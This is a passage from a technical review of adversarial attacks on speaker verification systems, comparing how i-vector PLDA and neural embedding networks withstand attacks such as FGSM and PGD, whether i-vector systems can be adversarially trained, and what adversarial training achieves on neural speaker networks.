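In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) list x-vectors, ECAPA-TDNN and ResNets as the common ways to compute embeddings. They ran their experiments on ECAPA-TDNN, two ResNet variants and CAM++, a lightweight network of about ECAPA-TDNN's size. Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) tested a similar set of networks for *SVeritas*, a benchmark of verification under difficult conditions, and added WavLM, the newer ReDimNet and MFA-Conformer, which combines convolution with attention. Despite its self-supervised training, the base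 version of WavLM had an EER of 13.7% on clean studio recordings of women, against 3.7% for ECAPA-TDNN and 1.5% for ReDimNet.

Neither group tested an i-vector system. Research on adversarial attacks uses i-vectors mainly for comparison. Chen and colleagues, for example, used a ready-made i-vector system from Kaldi, a popular open-source toolkit. Their limited role in research tells us little about their use in voice-authentication products, where i-vectors were still common in 2018. Replacing them in a product means recomputing every customer's stored voiceprint.

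### How the two families learn

| | i-vector PLDA | Neural embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Make the training data likely under the model | Name the training speaker |
| Use of speaker labels | PLDA stage only | Whole network, except a self-supervised front end |
| Parameter updates | EM re-estimates each model from statistics of the whole training set | Gradient steps on small batches change all layers together |
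| Retraining | One model at a time; a change to an early one means refitting those after it | Any choice of layers, starting from their current weights |
| Adding a user | Store an embedding | Store an embedding |

A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of recordings. Chen and colleagues trained AudioNet on 25,652 recordings in batches of 128, with 300 passes through the whole set, or about 60,000 steps. Extending the calculation behind each step back to the waveform gives the gradient that attackers use in FGSM and PGD.

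The two training methods also handle mistakes differently. A recording that the neural network assigns to the wrong person produces a large loss, so it strongly influences the weight updates. EM fits the background model and T without measuring whether the finished system would recognise the speaker, so recordings that the system gets wrong don't influence the fit any more than others.

I-vector and neural systems overlap in both supervision and size. I-vectors are learned without speaker labels, but PLDA needs them, and a neural system built on WavLM gets much of its training from unlabelled speech. The four networks that Bai and colleagues attacked range from 6.4 to 50.2 million parameters, and the largest is about the size of a large i-vector system.

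### The first attack on speaker verification

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues knew of no earlier adversarial attack on speaker verification when they published *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (2018). They attacked an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the frames in order and carries a memory from one to the next. It computed an embedding for the test recording, averaged the embeddings of the enrolment recordings, and took the cosine between the two. A learned scale and offset converted the cosine into a probability that the speakers matched. The design is called end-to-end because training on matching and non-matching examples adjusted the network, scale and offset together, including in effect the decision threshold.

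They trained four versions, using two speech collections and two kinds of features, and attacked the features of the test recording with white-box FGSM.

| Speech collection and features | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 85.5% | 37.5% | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 87.5% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 84.3% | 24.4% | 11.0% | 79.2% |
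| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.1% | 10.2% | 1.7% | 82.1% |

A strict threshold did not stop the attack. Before the attack, the last system accepted only 1.7% of impostors, and if half of its trials were genuine, as in training, it must have rejected about a third of its real users. The attack still got 82.1% of impostors accepted. Eight listeners each compared 50 pairs of original and adversarial recordings and tried to identify which one a repeated sample matched. They were right 54% of the time (216 of 400 answers), which is within the range expected from guessing.

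As in the later i-vector experiments, the attackers fed the altered features straight into the network. When Kreuk and colleagues rebuilt audio from adversarial features and tested it on a network trained on the other speech collection with a different type of features, false acceptances rose from 12% to 46%. When only the type of features differed, they rose from 16% to 46%. Rebuilding the audio caused some of these false acceptances, since clean rebuilt audio produced a far higher rate than the 4.9% that the YOHO system with MFCCs had on original features.

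These were weak systems. Kreuk and colleagues trained on about 16 hours of speech from YOHO, while the architecture's developers had 333 hours of people saying "OK Google". Kreuk's results left open whether a better network would resist adversarial attacks.

### Better networks under attack

Villalba, Zhang and Dehak (2020) studied that question in *x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks*. They tested three x-vector architectures that had been among the best in recent evaluations, and added the perturbation to the waveform, so the attack no longer required access to the features. All three were highly vulnerable to white-box FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, even at signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 60 dB. At 60 dB, the perturbation has a millionth of the power of the speech. Perturbations computed on smaller networks also fooled a larger one.

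In the 2021 follow-up, Villalba and colleagues reported that the EER in this benchmark could reach 50%, equivalent to guessing, at ratios above 20 dB. Against a network with an angular margin of 0.3, they collected 3,475 successful attacks on speaker identification at around 40 dB, 1,738 at 50 dB and only 316 at 60 dB. These are counts, not success rates, but they suggest that attacks at 60 dB can fool the network but don't do so routinely.

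Joshi and colleagues found networks with an angular-margin loss extremely vulnerable to iterative attacks, but these networks withstood FGSM at small perturbation budgets. Some networks are harder to fool than others. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) had to double the perturbation budget on the features, from 0.3 for a ResNet to 0.6 for a time-delay x-vector system, to do comparable damage.

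The 2026 experiments by Bai and colleagues show how much such differences depend on attack effort. They attacked 4,000 verification trials, half genuine and half impostor, with white-box PGD on the waveform. The table gives each network's EER.

| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25% | 12.95% | 47.95% | 70.60% | 80.60% |
| CAM++ | 0.85% | 11.50% | 43.10% | 68.00% | 80.25% |
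| ResNet | 0.70% | 9.30% | 39.30% | 65.50% | 83.95% |
| SimAMResNet | 0.20% | 7.95% | 35.35% | 58.65% | 78.60% |

The attack could change each audio sample by at most 30 units. If these are 16-bit units, as the reported noise levels suggest, the limit is about 0.0009 of the maximum amplitude, less than half the 0.002 that Chen and colleagues allowed. Each step moved a sample by one unit, so five steps could change it by at most five, yet they multiplied ECAPA-TDNN's error rate by ten. A ranking from a short attack mostly measures how quickly each network fails. Up to 50 steps, the more accurate networks are also more robust. By 200 steps, the ResNet does worse than ECAPA-TDNN, although it did better in the shorter attacks, and all four networks score most impostors above most genuine users.

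The figures in SVeritas are harder to use. Baali and colleagues report EERs under FGSM between 37.6% for ReDimNet and 52.6% for ECAPA-TDNN, and under FAKEBOB between 10.8% and 62.4% for the same two networks. They call MFA-Conformer the most robust, although ReDimNet has the lower EER under both attacks. The test design is a bigger problem because, by their description, both recordings in a pair come from one speaker, and the system should accept an untouched pair but reject one with an altered recording. A perturbation that changed no scores would then produce an EER of 50%. A high EER is therefore poor evidence that an impostor would be accepted.

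### Are neural systems more fragile?

Chen and colleagues attacked both families with the same software and the same limit of 0.002 on changes to the waveform. FAKEBOB and SirenAttack are black-box attacks that use only the system's scores. The table shows accuracy under attack without any defence.

| Attack | i-vector PLDA | AudioNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.06% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 19.61% |
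| FAKEBOB | 19.8% | 0.35% |
| SirenAttack | 18.7% | 0.38% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 0% |

Ten steps of PGD defeat both systems completely, so that row doesn't show which is more robust. The two systems had different tasks, which could explain why AudioNet looks more fragile under the weaker attacks. The i-vector system chose among ten enrolled speakers and AudioNet among 251 training speakers. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the attacker only had to make the system prefer the nearest wrong speaker, and the nearest of 250 is likely to be much closer than the nearest of nine. If the wrong speakers' distances were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the nearest of nine would be 1 away on average, and the nearest of 250 only 0.04.

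The two systems also used different features, and their test recordings averaged 11.7 seconds for AudioNet and 4.3 seconds for the i-vector system. A longer recording gives the system more evidence and the attacker more samples to alter. For each gradient estimate, FAKEBOB tried 300 random variations of the recording against AudioNet but only 50 against the i-vector system.

The smallest successful perturbation is a more informative measure than accuracy at a fixed budget. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, AudioNet failed at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 55.9 dB, and the i-vector system failed at 51 to 53 dB with similar confidence settings. The attacker needed roughly half as much noise power against AudioNet as against the i-vector system. The difference in the number of speakers could account for that gap as well.

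In attacks on features, by contrast, the i-vector system appears more vulnerable. At ε = 0.3, single-step FGSM raised the EER of Li and colleagues' MFCC i-vector system to 81.8%, while their later five-step attack raised a neural system's EER to only 39.9%. This comparison is also imperfect, because it spans two studies whose limits on feature changes may not be equivalent.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether i-vector PLDA systems or neural networks are more robust. A fair test would enrol the same people in both systems, perturb the same waveforms, and record the smallest change that reverses each decision. Existing results do show that neither design withstands a competent white-box attack at a noise level most listeners would overlook, even though the newer networks have much lower error rates on ordinary speech.

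## Whether an i-vector PLDA system can be adversarially trained

Researchers have adversarially trained several neural speaker networks. Chen and colleagues left i-vector PLDA out of their 2022 adversarial training experiments because they considered it impossible to train the system this way. Whether they were right depends on how much of the system's usual training procedure one is willing to change.

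### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training recordings. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made each recording as damaging as the perturbation budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

Here x is a training recording, y is its speaker's label, and the maximum is taken over all permitted perturbations δ. L is the system's own loss, usually the cross-entropy, which the attacker wants to raise.

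Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a real system, so training alternates between two approximate steps. PGD first perturbs each recording in a batch to raise the loss while θ stays fixed. A gradient step then holds the perturbations fixed and changes θ to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. For the next batch, PGD computes new perturbations against the updated model. If training used a fixed set of adversarial examples instead, the model could learn to handle those and stay vulnerable to others.

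### The claim and the reasoning behind it

Chen and colleagues wrote that i-vector PLDA "cannot be adversarially trained due to unsupervised learning", and adversarially trained only the neural network AudioNet. All their results for adversarial training, alone or combined with other defences, therefore come from that network.

The claim that an i-vector PLDA system cannot be adversarially trained was not explained, but the reasoning is presumably that adversarial training needs a loss that compares the system's answer with a correct label. EM fits the background model and the matrix T by making the training data likely, and uses no labels, so there is no such loss for an attacker to raise or for gradient steps to lower.

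The description of EM is accurate, but the same researchers' attacks show that a labelled loss is available. They attacked the i-vector system with PGD by computing the cross-entropy between its scores for the enrolled speakers and the correct answer, then backpropagating to the waveform. Adversarial training also requires a way to update the system's parameters in response to such attacks, which the standard recipe lacks.

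### Speaker labels in the standard recipe

The PLDA stage does use labels, and Li and colleagues call it "a supervised version of factor analysis". Chen and colleagues used Kaldi's version of PLDA. *Deep Discriminant Analysis for i-vector Based Robust Speaker Recognition* (2018) explains that this version has a separate hidden variable for each speaker.

A system that learns without labels has to score its i-vectors without PLDA. Huh, Heo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition*, scored them by cosine similarity and measured an equal error rate (EER) of 15.3% on VoxCeleb1. Li and colleagues' MFCC system, which used PLDA, had an EER of 7.2% on test speakers from the same collection. The two systems differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that labels matter a good deal.

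Labels alone do not supply a suitable loss, though. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Objective Optimization Training of PLDA for Speaker Verification* that the usual objective raises the likelihood of the data and ignores the distinction between speakers. Here too, EM does not measure whether the resulting scores lead to correct decisions. The claim is therefore correct that no stage of the recipe minimises recognition errors, although it wrongly describes the whole system as unsupervised.

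The earlier stages could also use speaker labels, since the training collections normally have them. Novotný and colleagues trained their background model and T on collections that include 13,916 identified speakers from one set of telephone calls alone, but EM does not use the labels when it fits T.

### Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training would still be possible without any labels, because several methods choose the perturbation without them. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) looks for the small perturbation that most alters a model's predicted class probabilities, regardless of the correct class, and trains the model to keep those probabilities steady. The model still has to predict classes, so the method suits partly labelled data.

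*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) describes adversarial training without class labels. Contrastive learning treats two versions of the same image as a match and other images as mismatches. The attack perturbs an image so that the network confuses it with other images, and training then corrects the confusion.

Something similar would be possible with speech. Huh and colleagues trained a neural speaker network without labels by cutting two segments from each recording. They assumed that these came from the same speaker, and that segments of different recordings came from different speakers. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the embeddings of the two segments of recording i, and S measures their similarity, the loss is

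-log [ exp S(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(aᵢ, bⱼ) ].

An attacker could perturb one segment to raise this loss. If the embeddings were i-vectors, gradient steps on T could lower it again.

*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) describes another approach, in which the perturbation moves the input's representation as far as possible from the original. For an i-vector w, this would mean maximising ‖w(x + δ) - w(x)‖. Training could not minimise that distance alone, because setting T = 0 would reduce it to zero by making every i-vector zero. The training objective would need a second term that favours informative i-vectors.

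The parameter update need not be a gradient step either. Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of the i-vector model, compresses data to a few numbers and chooses the directions that allow the best reconstruction. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary alter the compressed numbers and minimises the worst-case reconstruction error. A formula gives the worst perturbation. The algorithm alternates between updating the matrix that compresses the data and the matrix that reconstructs it, and holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the second. EM also alternates between two updates, so it resembles this procedure more than it resembles neural network training.

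Vävinggren and colleagues wanted a simpler representation that uses fewer input variables, and they say explicitly that robustness was not their goal. Awasthi (2019) did pursue robustness in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, looking for a subspace that keeps the reconstruction error small and resists small changes to the input. Finding the best such subspace is computationally intractable, whereas ordinary PCA is not, but efficient approximate methods exist. These results show that unsupervised linear models can be trained against an adversary, but not how well an i-vector system trained this way would recognise speakers.

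### Training the PLDA stage on its mistakes

The simplest way to give i-vector PLDA a labelled loss is to keep its scoring formula and change how its parameters are found. In discriminative PLDA, the matrices Λ and Γ and the constant k no longer have to follow from the covariances B and W. Training adjusts them directly to classify pairs of recordings. For a pair with score s, the binary cross-entropy loss is

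-log σ(s) for the same speaker and -log(1 - σ(s)) for different speakers, where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

In the earlier one-dimensional example, an impostor's recording scored -0.20, and shifting the embedding by 0.2 raised the score to 0.13. The loss on this pair is 0.60 before the attack and 0.76 after it. Ordinary discriminative training would be used to reduce the loss before the attack, while adversarial training would be used to reduce the loss after it.

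Two papers express the whole scoring stage as a small neural network. In *NPLDA* (2020), the preparatory linear projection becomes one layer, length normalisation becomes an activation function, and the PLDA formula becomes a quadratic layer. Training starts from the parameters of an ordinary PLDA system and continues by backpropagation. *Pairwise Discriminative Neural PLDA for Speaker Verification* (2020) adds a penalty for scores that move away from those of the original PLDA model, to prevent overfitting. Both papers used x-vectors, but the layers would also accept i-vectors.

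### Training the whole system on its mistakes

Rohdin, Silnova and colleagues went further in *End-to-end DNN Based Speaker Recognition Inspired by i-vector and PLDA*, converting all three stages into a feed-forward network. The first module has four hidden layers and learns to reproduce the background model's probabilities for each frame. A fixed layer then calculates the usual statistics. The second module imitates the i-vector extractor, and the third is discriminative PLDA. The team trained each module separately, then trained all three together on same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting parameters.

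The table gives their EERs on three multilingual test sets.

| System | 2016 NIST evaluation | Short recordings | Long telephone recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vectors with standard PLDA | 17.6% | 10.3% | 3.90% |
| i-vectors with discriminative PLDA | 16.9% | 9.5% | 3.46% |
| Network, last two modules trained together | 15.2% | 8.6% | 3.12% |
| Network, all modules trained together | 15.2% | 8.7% | 3.13% |

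Discriminative training of the PLDA stage alone reduced errors on all three sets, and training it together with the second module reduced them further. Also training the first module made almost no difference. Rohdin and colleagues suggest that their batches may have been too small, since the first module has to process every frame of every recording. They raised the batch size from about 2 pairs of recordings to 75 by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, but they used 5,000 pairs when training only the later modules.

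This network imitates an i-vector extractor but does not contain one, so one could object that it is no longer an i-vector system. That objection does not apply to the 2018 experiments by Novotný and colleagues, which kept the exact i-vector formula, the background model and a standard PLDA stage, and changed only the values in T.

They first trained T by EM in the usual way and added a classifier that predicts the training speaker from the i-vector. They trained the classifier with T fixed, then trained both together with the cross-entropy loss on 3,493 speakers who had at least five recordings each. These speakers had 177,336 recordings in total, including copies with added noise, reverberation or cuts. Afterwards they discarded the classifier and fitted PLDA to the new i-vectors.

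The next table shows EERs for the 400-dimensional system. "Augmented" means that the training data included altered copies.

| Training of T | Telephone speech, clean PLDA | Telephone speech, augmented PLDA | Noisy speech, clean PLDA | Noisy speech, augmented PLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, clean | 2.23% | 3.36% | 4.43% | 3.66% |
| EM, augmented | 2.43% | 3.73% | 4.51% | 3.90% |
| EM, then cross-entropy, augmented | 1.97% | 3.25% | 3.97% | 3.44% |

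With PLDA trained on clean data, cross-entropy training reduced the EER on telephone speech from 2.23% to 1.97%. EM training had not benefited from the augmented data, even on noisy speech. Novotný and colleagues attribute this to the labelled loss pushing T to leave out variation that does not help tell speakers apart. They did not report cross-entropy training on clean data alone, so their table does not separate the effect of the labelled loss from that of the augmented data.

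The training also did not converge when T started from random values, and a poorly trained classifier made the changes to T useless or harmful. A 2019 follow-up from the same group, *Factorization of Discriminatively Trained i-vector Extractor for Speaker Recognition*, represented T with 7.5 times fewer parameters, which made training about four times faster. In this version T could start from random values, but only because the first pass through the data pulled it strongly towards the T that EM had found. The new system's EER on telephone speech was 2.20%, barely better than the original system's.

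These experiments supply the step missing from the standard recipe by showing that the gradient of a labelled loss can update the PLDA parameters, T, and an approximation of the background model. However, nobody in these studies attacked the retrained systems. Lower error rates on ordinary speech are not evidence of robustness, as the newer neural networks show.

### Adversarial examples in likelihood training

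A seemingly easier solution is to keep EM and add adversarial examples to its training data. Training against an adversary can make a likelihood more stable. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) showed this for GLOW, a neural network that learns the probability distribution of images without labels. The attack made ordinary images look improbable. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on one image collection, in bits per dimension, where a lower number means the image looks more probable.

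| Training images | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 | 14 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Half clean, half adversarial | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Pope and colleagues also worked out how adversarial training changes a simple Gaussian model. The most damaging perturbation moves each point away from the mean. Refitting the model to the moved points leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance, so the likelihood falls off more slowly and the next attack does less harm.

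A speaker verification system, however, decides by the ratio of two likelihoods, so making each likelihood more stable does not necessarily improve the decision. In the one-dimensional example, the between-speaker variance is 1, the within-speaker variance is 0.25, and the user enrols with an embedding of 1. Suppose engineers refit PLDA after shifting every training embedding by +0.2 or -0.2 at random. The shifts have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, so the within-speaker variance rises to 0.29. The predicted distribution for the user's next recording changes from N(0.8, 0.45) to N(0.78, 0.51), and the one for a random person's recording changes from N(0, 1.25) to N(0, 1.29).

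The attacked impostor, at 0.2, now scores 0.15 instead of 0.13. Training has raised the model's estimate of how much a person's recordings vary, so a value of 0.2 is less unusual under the model for someone who enrolled at 1. The next table compares this with two other ways of shifting the training embeddings, assuming that each speaker has many recordings and that the system accepts scores above zero.

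| Shifts in the training data | Between-speaker variance | Within-speaker variance | Impostor's score, no attack | Impostor's score, attack of 0.2 | Shift needed for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | -0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 in a random direction | 1 | 0.29 | -0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 towards a random other speaker | 0.79 | 0.28 | -0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 away from the speaker's own mean | 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.18 | none |

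Shifts towards other speakers are closest to a real impersonation attempt, and refitting on them leaves the system about as vulnerable as before. The last row uses the attack that Pope and colleagues analysed. In that case, the refitted system accepts the impostor even without an attack.

Adding random shifts to the training data makes the score less sensitive, so the same attack raises it by 0.28 instead of 0.33. But the impostor also starts closer to the threshold, which outweighs the gain. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 0.05 would largely undo the damage, and the impostor would again need a shift of 0.12. In one dimension, retraining therefore has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold.

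With more dimensions, perturbed training data could help. Suppose there is a second direction in which the between-speaker variance is also 1 but the within-speaker variance is only 0.01. PLDA relies heavily on such a direction because each speaker's recordings barely vary along it. For a user at 1 and an impostor at 0, a small shift toward the user raises the score at a rate of 49.8 per unit, compared with 1.78 in the original direction, so an attacker would concentrate on the second direction. Adding random shifts of 0.2 to the training data raises its within-speaker variance to 0.05 and cuts the rate to 9.8, so the refitted system would rely less on the direction that is easiest to exploit. The rate in the original direction only falls to 1.51.

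*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a related case where a learner fits two labelled Gaussian classes to worst-case perturbed data. The learned means keep their true values, but the learned covariance changes, which alters how much weight the classifier gives each direction.

Novotný and colleagues found that adding data augmented with ordinary noise to PLDA training reduced the EER on noisy speech from 4.43% to 3.66%, but raised it on telephone speech from 2.23% to 3.36%. Using the same kind of data to train T made results slightly worse on both. Adding adversarial examples to EM training might therefore help in the PLDA stage, but is less promising for T. It would not solve the min-max problem in either stage, because EM would still raise the likelihood of the perturbed recordings rather than reduce the errors they cause.

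### What adversarial training would involve

Searches of arXiv turn up no i-vector extractor or PLDA stage trained against adversarial examples, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Li and colleagues named adversarial training as a possible next step in their 2019 paper on i-vector systems, so they apparently thought it might be possible. In their follow-up, they tried to detect adversarial recordings instead.

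In speaker recognition, "adversarial training" can also mean training against a competing network, which makes the search harder. In Huh and colleagues' "augmentation adversarial training", a second network predicts whether two segments have the same background noise and reverberation, and the speaker network is trained to make that prediction fail. *Speaker verification using end-to-end adversarial language adaptation* (2018) uses a similar method to reduce the differences between languages, then scores the embeddings with PLDA. Neither method computes small perturbations to fool the system, so neither is adversarial training in the sense used here.

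Adversarial training of an i-vector PLDA system could combine existing components. Training would start from a system fitted by EM, since T did not converge from random values. For each batch of labelled pairs, PGD would perturb the test recordings using gradients backpropagated through PLDA, the i-vector formula and the background model. Training would then update the PLDA parameters, T, or both to reduce the binary cross-entropy on the perturbed pairs. With ten PGD steps, each update would need ten extra forward and backward passes, so training would take roughly eleven times as long. Training the background model as well would probably be the hardest part, given Rohdin and colleagues' difficulties with computer memory.

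Updating only the scoring parameters would be the easiest option for a company that already uses i-vectors, because its customers' stored i-vectors would remain valid. But this can only change the weight that scoring gives each direction. If an attacker can easily move the i-vector in every direction that distinguishes speakers, no choice of weights will stop the attack.

Changing the total variability matrix T offers more freedom, but less than changing the weights of a deep network. If the assignment of frames to components stays fixed, the i-vector is a linear function of the features, so shrinking T along one direction would reduce both the attacker's influence on the i-vector and the real differences between speakers. Training would have to find combinations of features that separate speakers well and are hard for an attacker to change, and no experiment has shown whether enough of them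 exist.

With the labelled loss, too, making the system more robust means rejecting more of the user's own recordings. In the one-dimensional example, the system accepts values between 0.12 and 2.38. To keep the same protection against an attacker who can add 0.2, it would have to raise the lower limit to 0.32. The share of the user's own recordings that fall below the limit would then rise from 15% to 24%.

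### In what sense "cannot" holds

The claim by Chen and colleagues is correct for the standard recipe, which has no step that reduces the speaker recognition loss. The training objective explains this more exactly than the presence or absence of labels, because PLDA uses labels without minimising recognition errors, and contrastive methods can train against an adversary without labels.

Nothing in the mathematics of an i-vector PLDA system prevents adversarial training, though it might work badly. The system is defined by its formulas, and its parameters can be estimated with EM or with gradient steps on a labelled loss. Novotný and colleagues used gradient steps to train T and still had an i-vector system. Their method would become adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues define it, if the training recordings were replaced with perturbed ones computed afresh with PGD for each batch.

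A developer with the resources for adversarial training would normally use them on a neural network rather than an i-vector PLDA system, because the neural network has lower error rates to begin with and already learns by gradient steps. Novotný and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their retrained i-vectors were less accurate than x-vectors, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes the current state of the art in speaker verification as neural. The main exception is an organisation that still depends on i-vectors and can't easily replace them.

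## What adversarial training achieves on neural speaker networks

A neural speaker network is already trained by gradient descent on a labelled loss, so adversarial training only has to change the training recordings. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared adversarial training with another defence, and Chen and colleagues (2022) tested it against a wider range of attacks. Both studies used small networks that identify 251 speakers. In both, the adversarially trained network still identified the speaker correctly in roughly half of the recordings under an attack that fooled the undefended network every time. The protection was much weaker against attacks that were not bound by the perturbation limit used in training.

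### The training loop and its cost

Each update of the network's weights takes four steps:

1. The software draws a batch of labelled recordings, 128 at a time in both studies.
2. It shifts every audio sample by a random amount within the budget ε, which gives PGD a random starting point.
3. It runs ten PGD steps to raise the cross-entropy loss while the weights stay fixed.
4. It runs the perturbed batch through the network once more and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

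Training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as long as usual. For AudioNet, the steps add about 600,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Jati and colleagues stopped at ten steps because more would have required too much computation. The defence does not make the finished network larger or slower.

Jati and colleagues filled half of each batch with unaltered recordings and gave both halves equal weight:

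loss = 0.5 · L(x) + 0.5 · L(x + δ).

Suppose the network gives the correct speaker a probability of 99% on the clean copy of a recording and 10% on the perturbed copy. The two losses are 0.01 and 2.30, so nearly all of the change to the weights comes from the perturbed copy. If the network later starts to misidentify speakers in clean recordings, the clean loss grows and pushes the weights back toward identifying them correctly.

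### Comparing FGSM, PGD and Lipschitz training

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of clean speech from LibriSpeech, training on 90% of each speaker's recordings and testing on the rest. Their attacks were white-box and untargeted, and altered the waveform. Their network had eight convolutional layers and 219,000 parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the smallest verification network that Bai and colleagues attacked.

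Without a defence, the network identified 94% of the clean test recordings correctly. PGD with 100 steps reduced this to 0%, even when the perturbation was 40 dB below the speech and the perturbed speech had a PESQ score above 4. Keeping the network secret would not have protected it either. In a separate transfer test, perturbations computed on a larger time-delay network cut the smaller network's accuracy from 98% to 16% with FGSM and to 8% with PGD.

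The researchers then trained the network in three ways. Two were adversarial training, with either single-step FGSM or ten-step PGD generating the perturbations. The third, adversarial Lipschitz regularisation, penalises a network whose output changes too fast. If f(x) is the list of log-probabilities for all training speakers, the penalty is

max{0, ‖f(x + δ) - f(x)‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂ - K}.

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the log-probabilities. The denominator is the L2 norm of the perturbation δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared sample values. K is the highest rate of change that the method does not penalise. The method searches for the δ that changes the output most, without needing speaker labels.

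The table gives accuracy for ε = 0.002, averaged over ten runs. The peak-limited Carlini-Wagner attack has the same limit on each sample as FGSM and PGD, while the L2 version has no fixed limit.

| Attack | No defence | FGSM training | Lipschitz penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, peak-limited | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
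| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points and left the network slightly more vulnerable to FGSM itself. Jati and colleagues do not explain this result. The network may have learned to handle single-step perturbations of the training recordings in a way that did not carry over to new recordings. A single step also rarely finds the most damaging perturbation, so FGSM training mostly lowers the loss on weaker ones.

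The Lipschitz penalty improved clean accuracy, perhaps because it reduced overfitting, but gave no protection against PGD, possibly because its search for the worst δ also took only one step. The method needed 2,500 passes through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training. Even if each PGD pass took eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one, the Lipschitz method took at least seven times as much computation overall as PGD training.

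Ten-step PGD training was the only defence that remained effective against the 100-step attack. Accuracy fell from about 48% against ten steps to 45% against 20 and 43% against 100, so the network also resisted attacks longer than those it was trained on. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps are enough to push the perturbation to the edge of the permitted range, and that more steps add little.

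Adding white noise to the training recordings, with a strength set by ε, left accuracy under PGD at 0% and lowered it under FGSM from 25% to 17%. Training on random noise evidently gives little protection against adversarial perturbations.

The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack can enlarge the perturbation until it succeeds, so the 9% accuracy does not show how much harder the defence made the attacker's task. The perturbations in this test were also very faint, at around 75 dB below the speech. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07, that is an average change of 0.000012 per sample, less than half of one level in a 16-bit sound file. Rounding the audio to 16 bits could destroy much of the perturbation.

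### Attacks unlike those used in training

Chen and colleagues trained AudioNet on the same 251 speakers with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.002 and attacked it in nine ways. The table shows accuracy on 2,887 test recordings.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| FGSM | 19.61% | 75.20% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 58.19% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.83% |
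| PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss, 10 steps | 0% | 58.95% |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss, 100 steps | 0% | 55.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 0% |
| FAKEBOB | 0.35% | 85.63% |
| SirenAttack | 0.38% | 86.73% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adversarial training made the network err 4.6 times as often on clean speech, raising its error rate from 0.94% to 4.33%.

The network was trained against ten-step PGD, so its 58.2% accuracy under that attack measures how well the resistance carries over to new recordings of the same people. With 100 steps, accuracy is only 4.4 points lower, in line with the earlier experiment. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the Carlini-Wagner loss makes no real difference. The network seems to have become less sensitive to small changes in general, at least within the limit of 0.002 per sample, and not just to changes found using one loss.

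The defence is still weaker than the 53.8% suggests. In these attacks, each PGD step moved a sample by a fifth of the budget, which can make the search jump back and forth around a good solution. When Chen and colleagues reduced the step to a fortieth of the budget, 100 steps lowered accuracy to 47.0%. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen recordings, so the margin of error is about three points and chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Jati and colleagues used the larger step throughout, so a tuned attack might also have lowered their 43%.

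On that evidence, a competent attacker who stays within the perturbation budget can defeat the network on about half of the recordings it would otherwise get right. This is much better than failing on all of them, but it is poor security if the attacker can choose which recording to alter or can try several.

The higher figures for the black-box attacks FAKEBOB and SirenAttack are partly due to the attacks being weaker. Both stop at the first perturbation that works, and they search less efficiently because they lack exact gradients. Adversarial training appears to have moved the nearest successful perturbation too far away for them to find on most recordings, although PGD could still find one on many of those recordings.

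After adversarial training, the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded on every recording, but it needed a louder perturbation. Its average SNR fell from 55.9 to 37.0 dB, which means it used about 78 times as much noise power.

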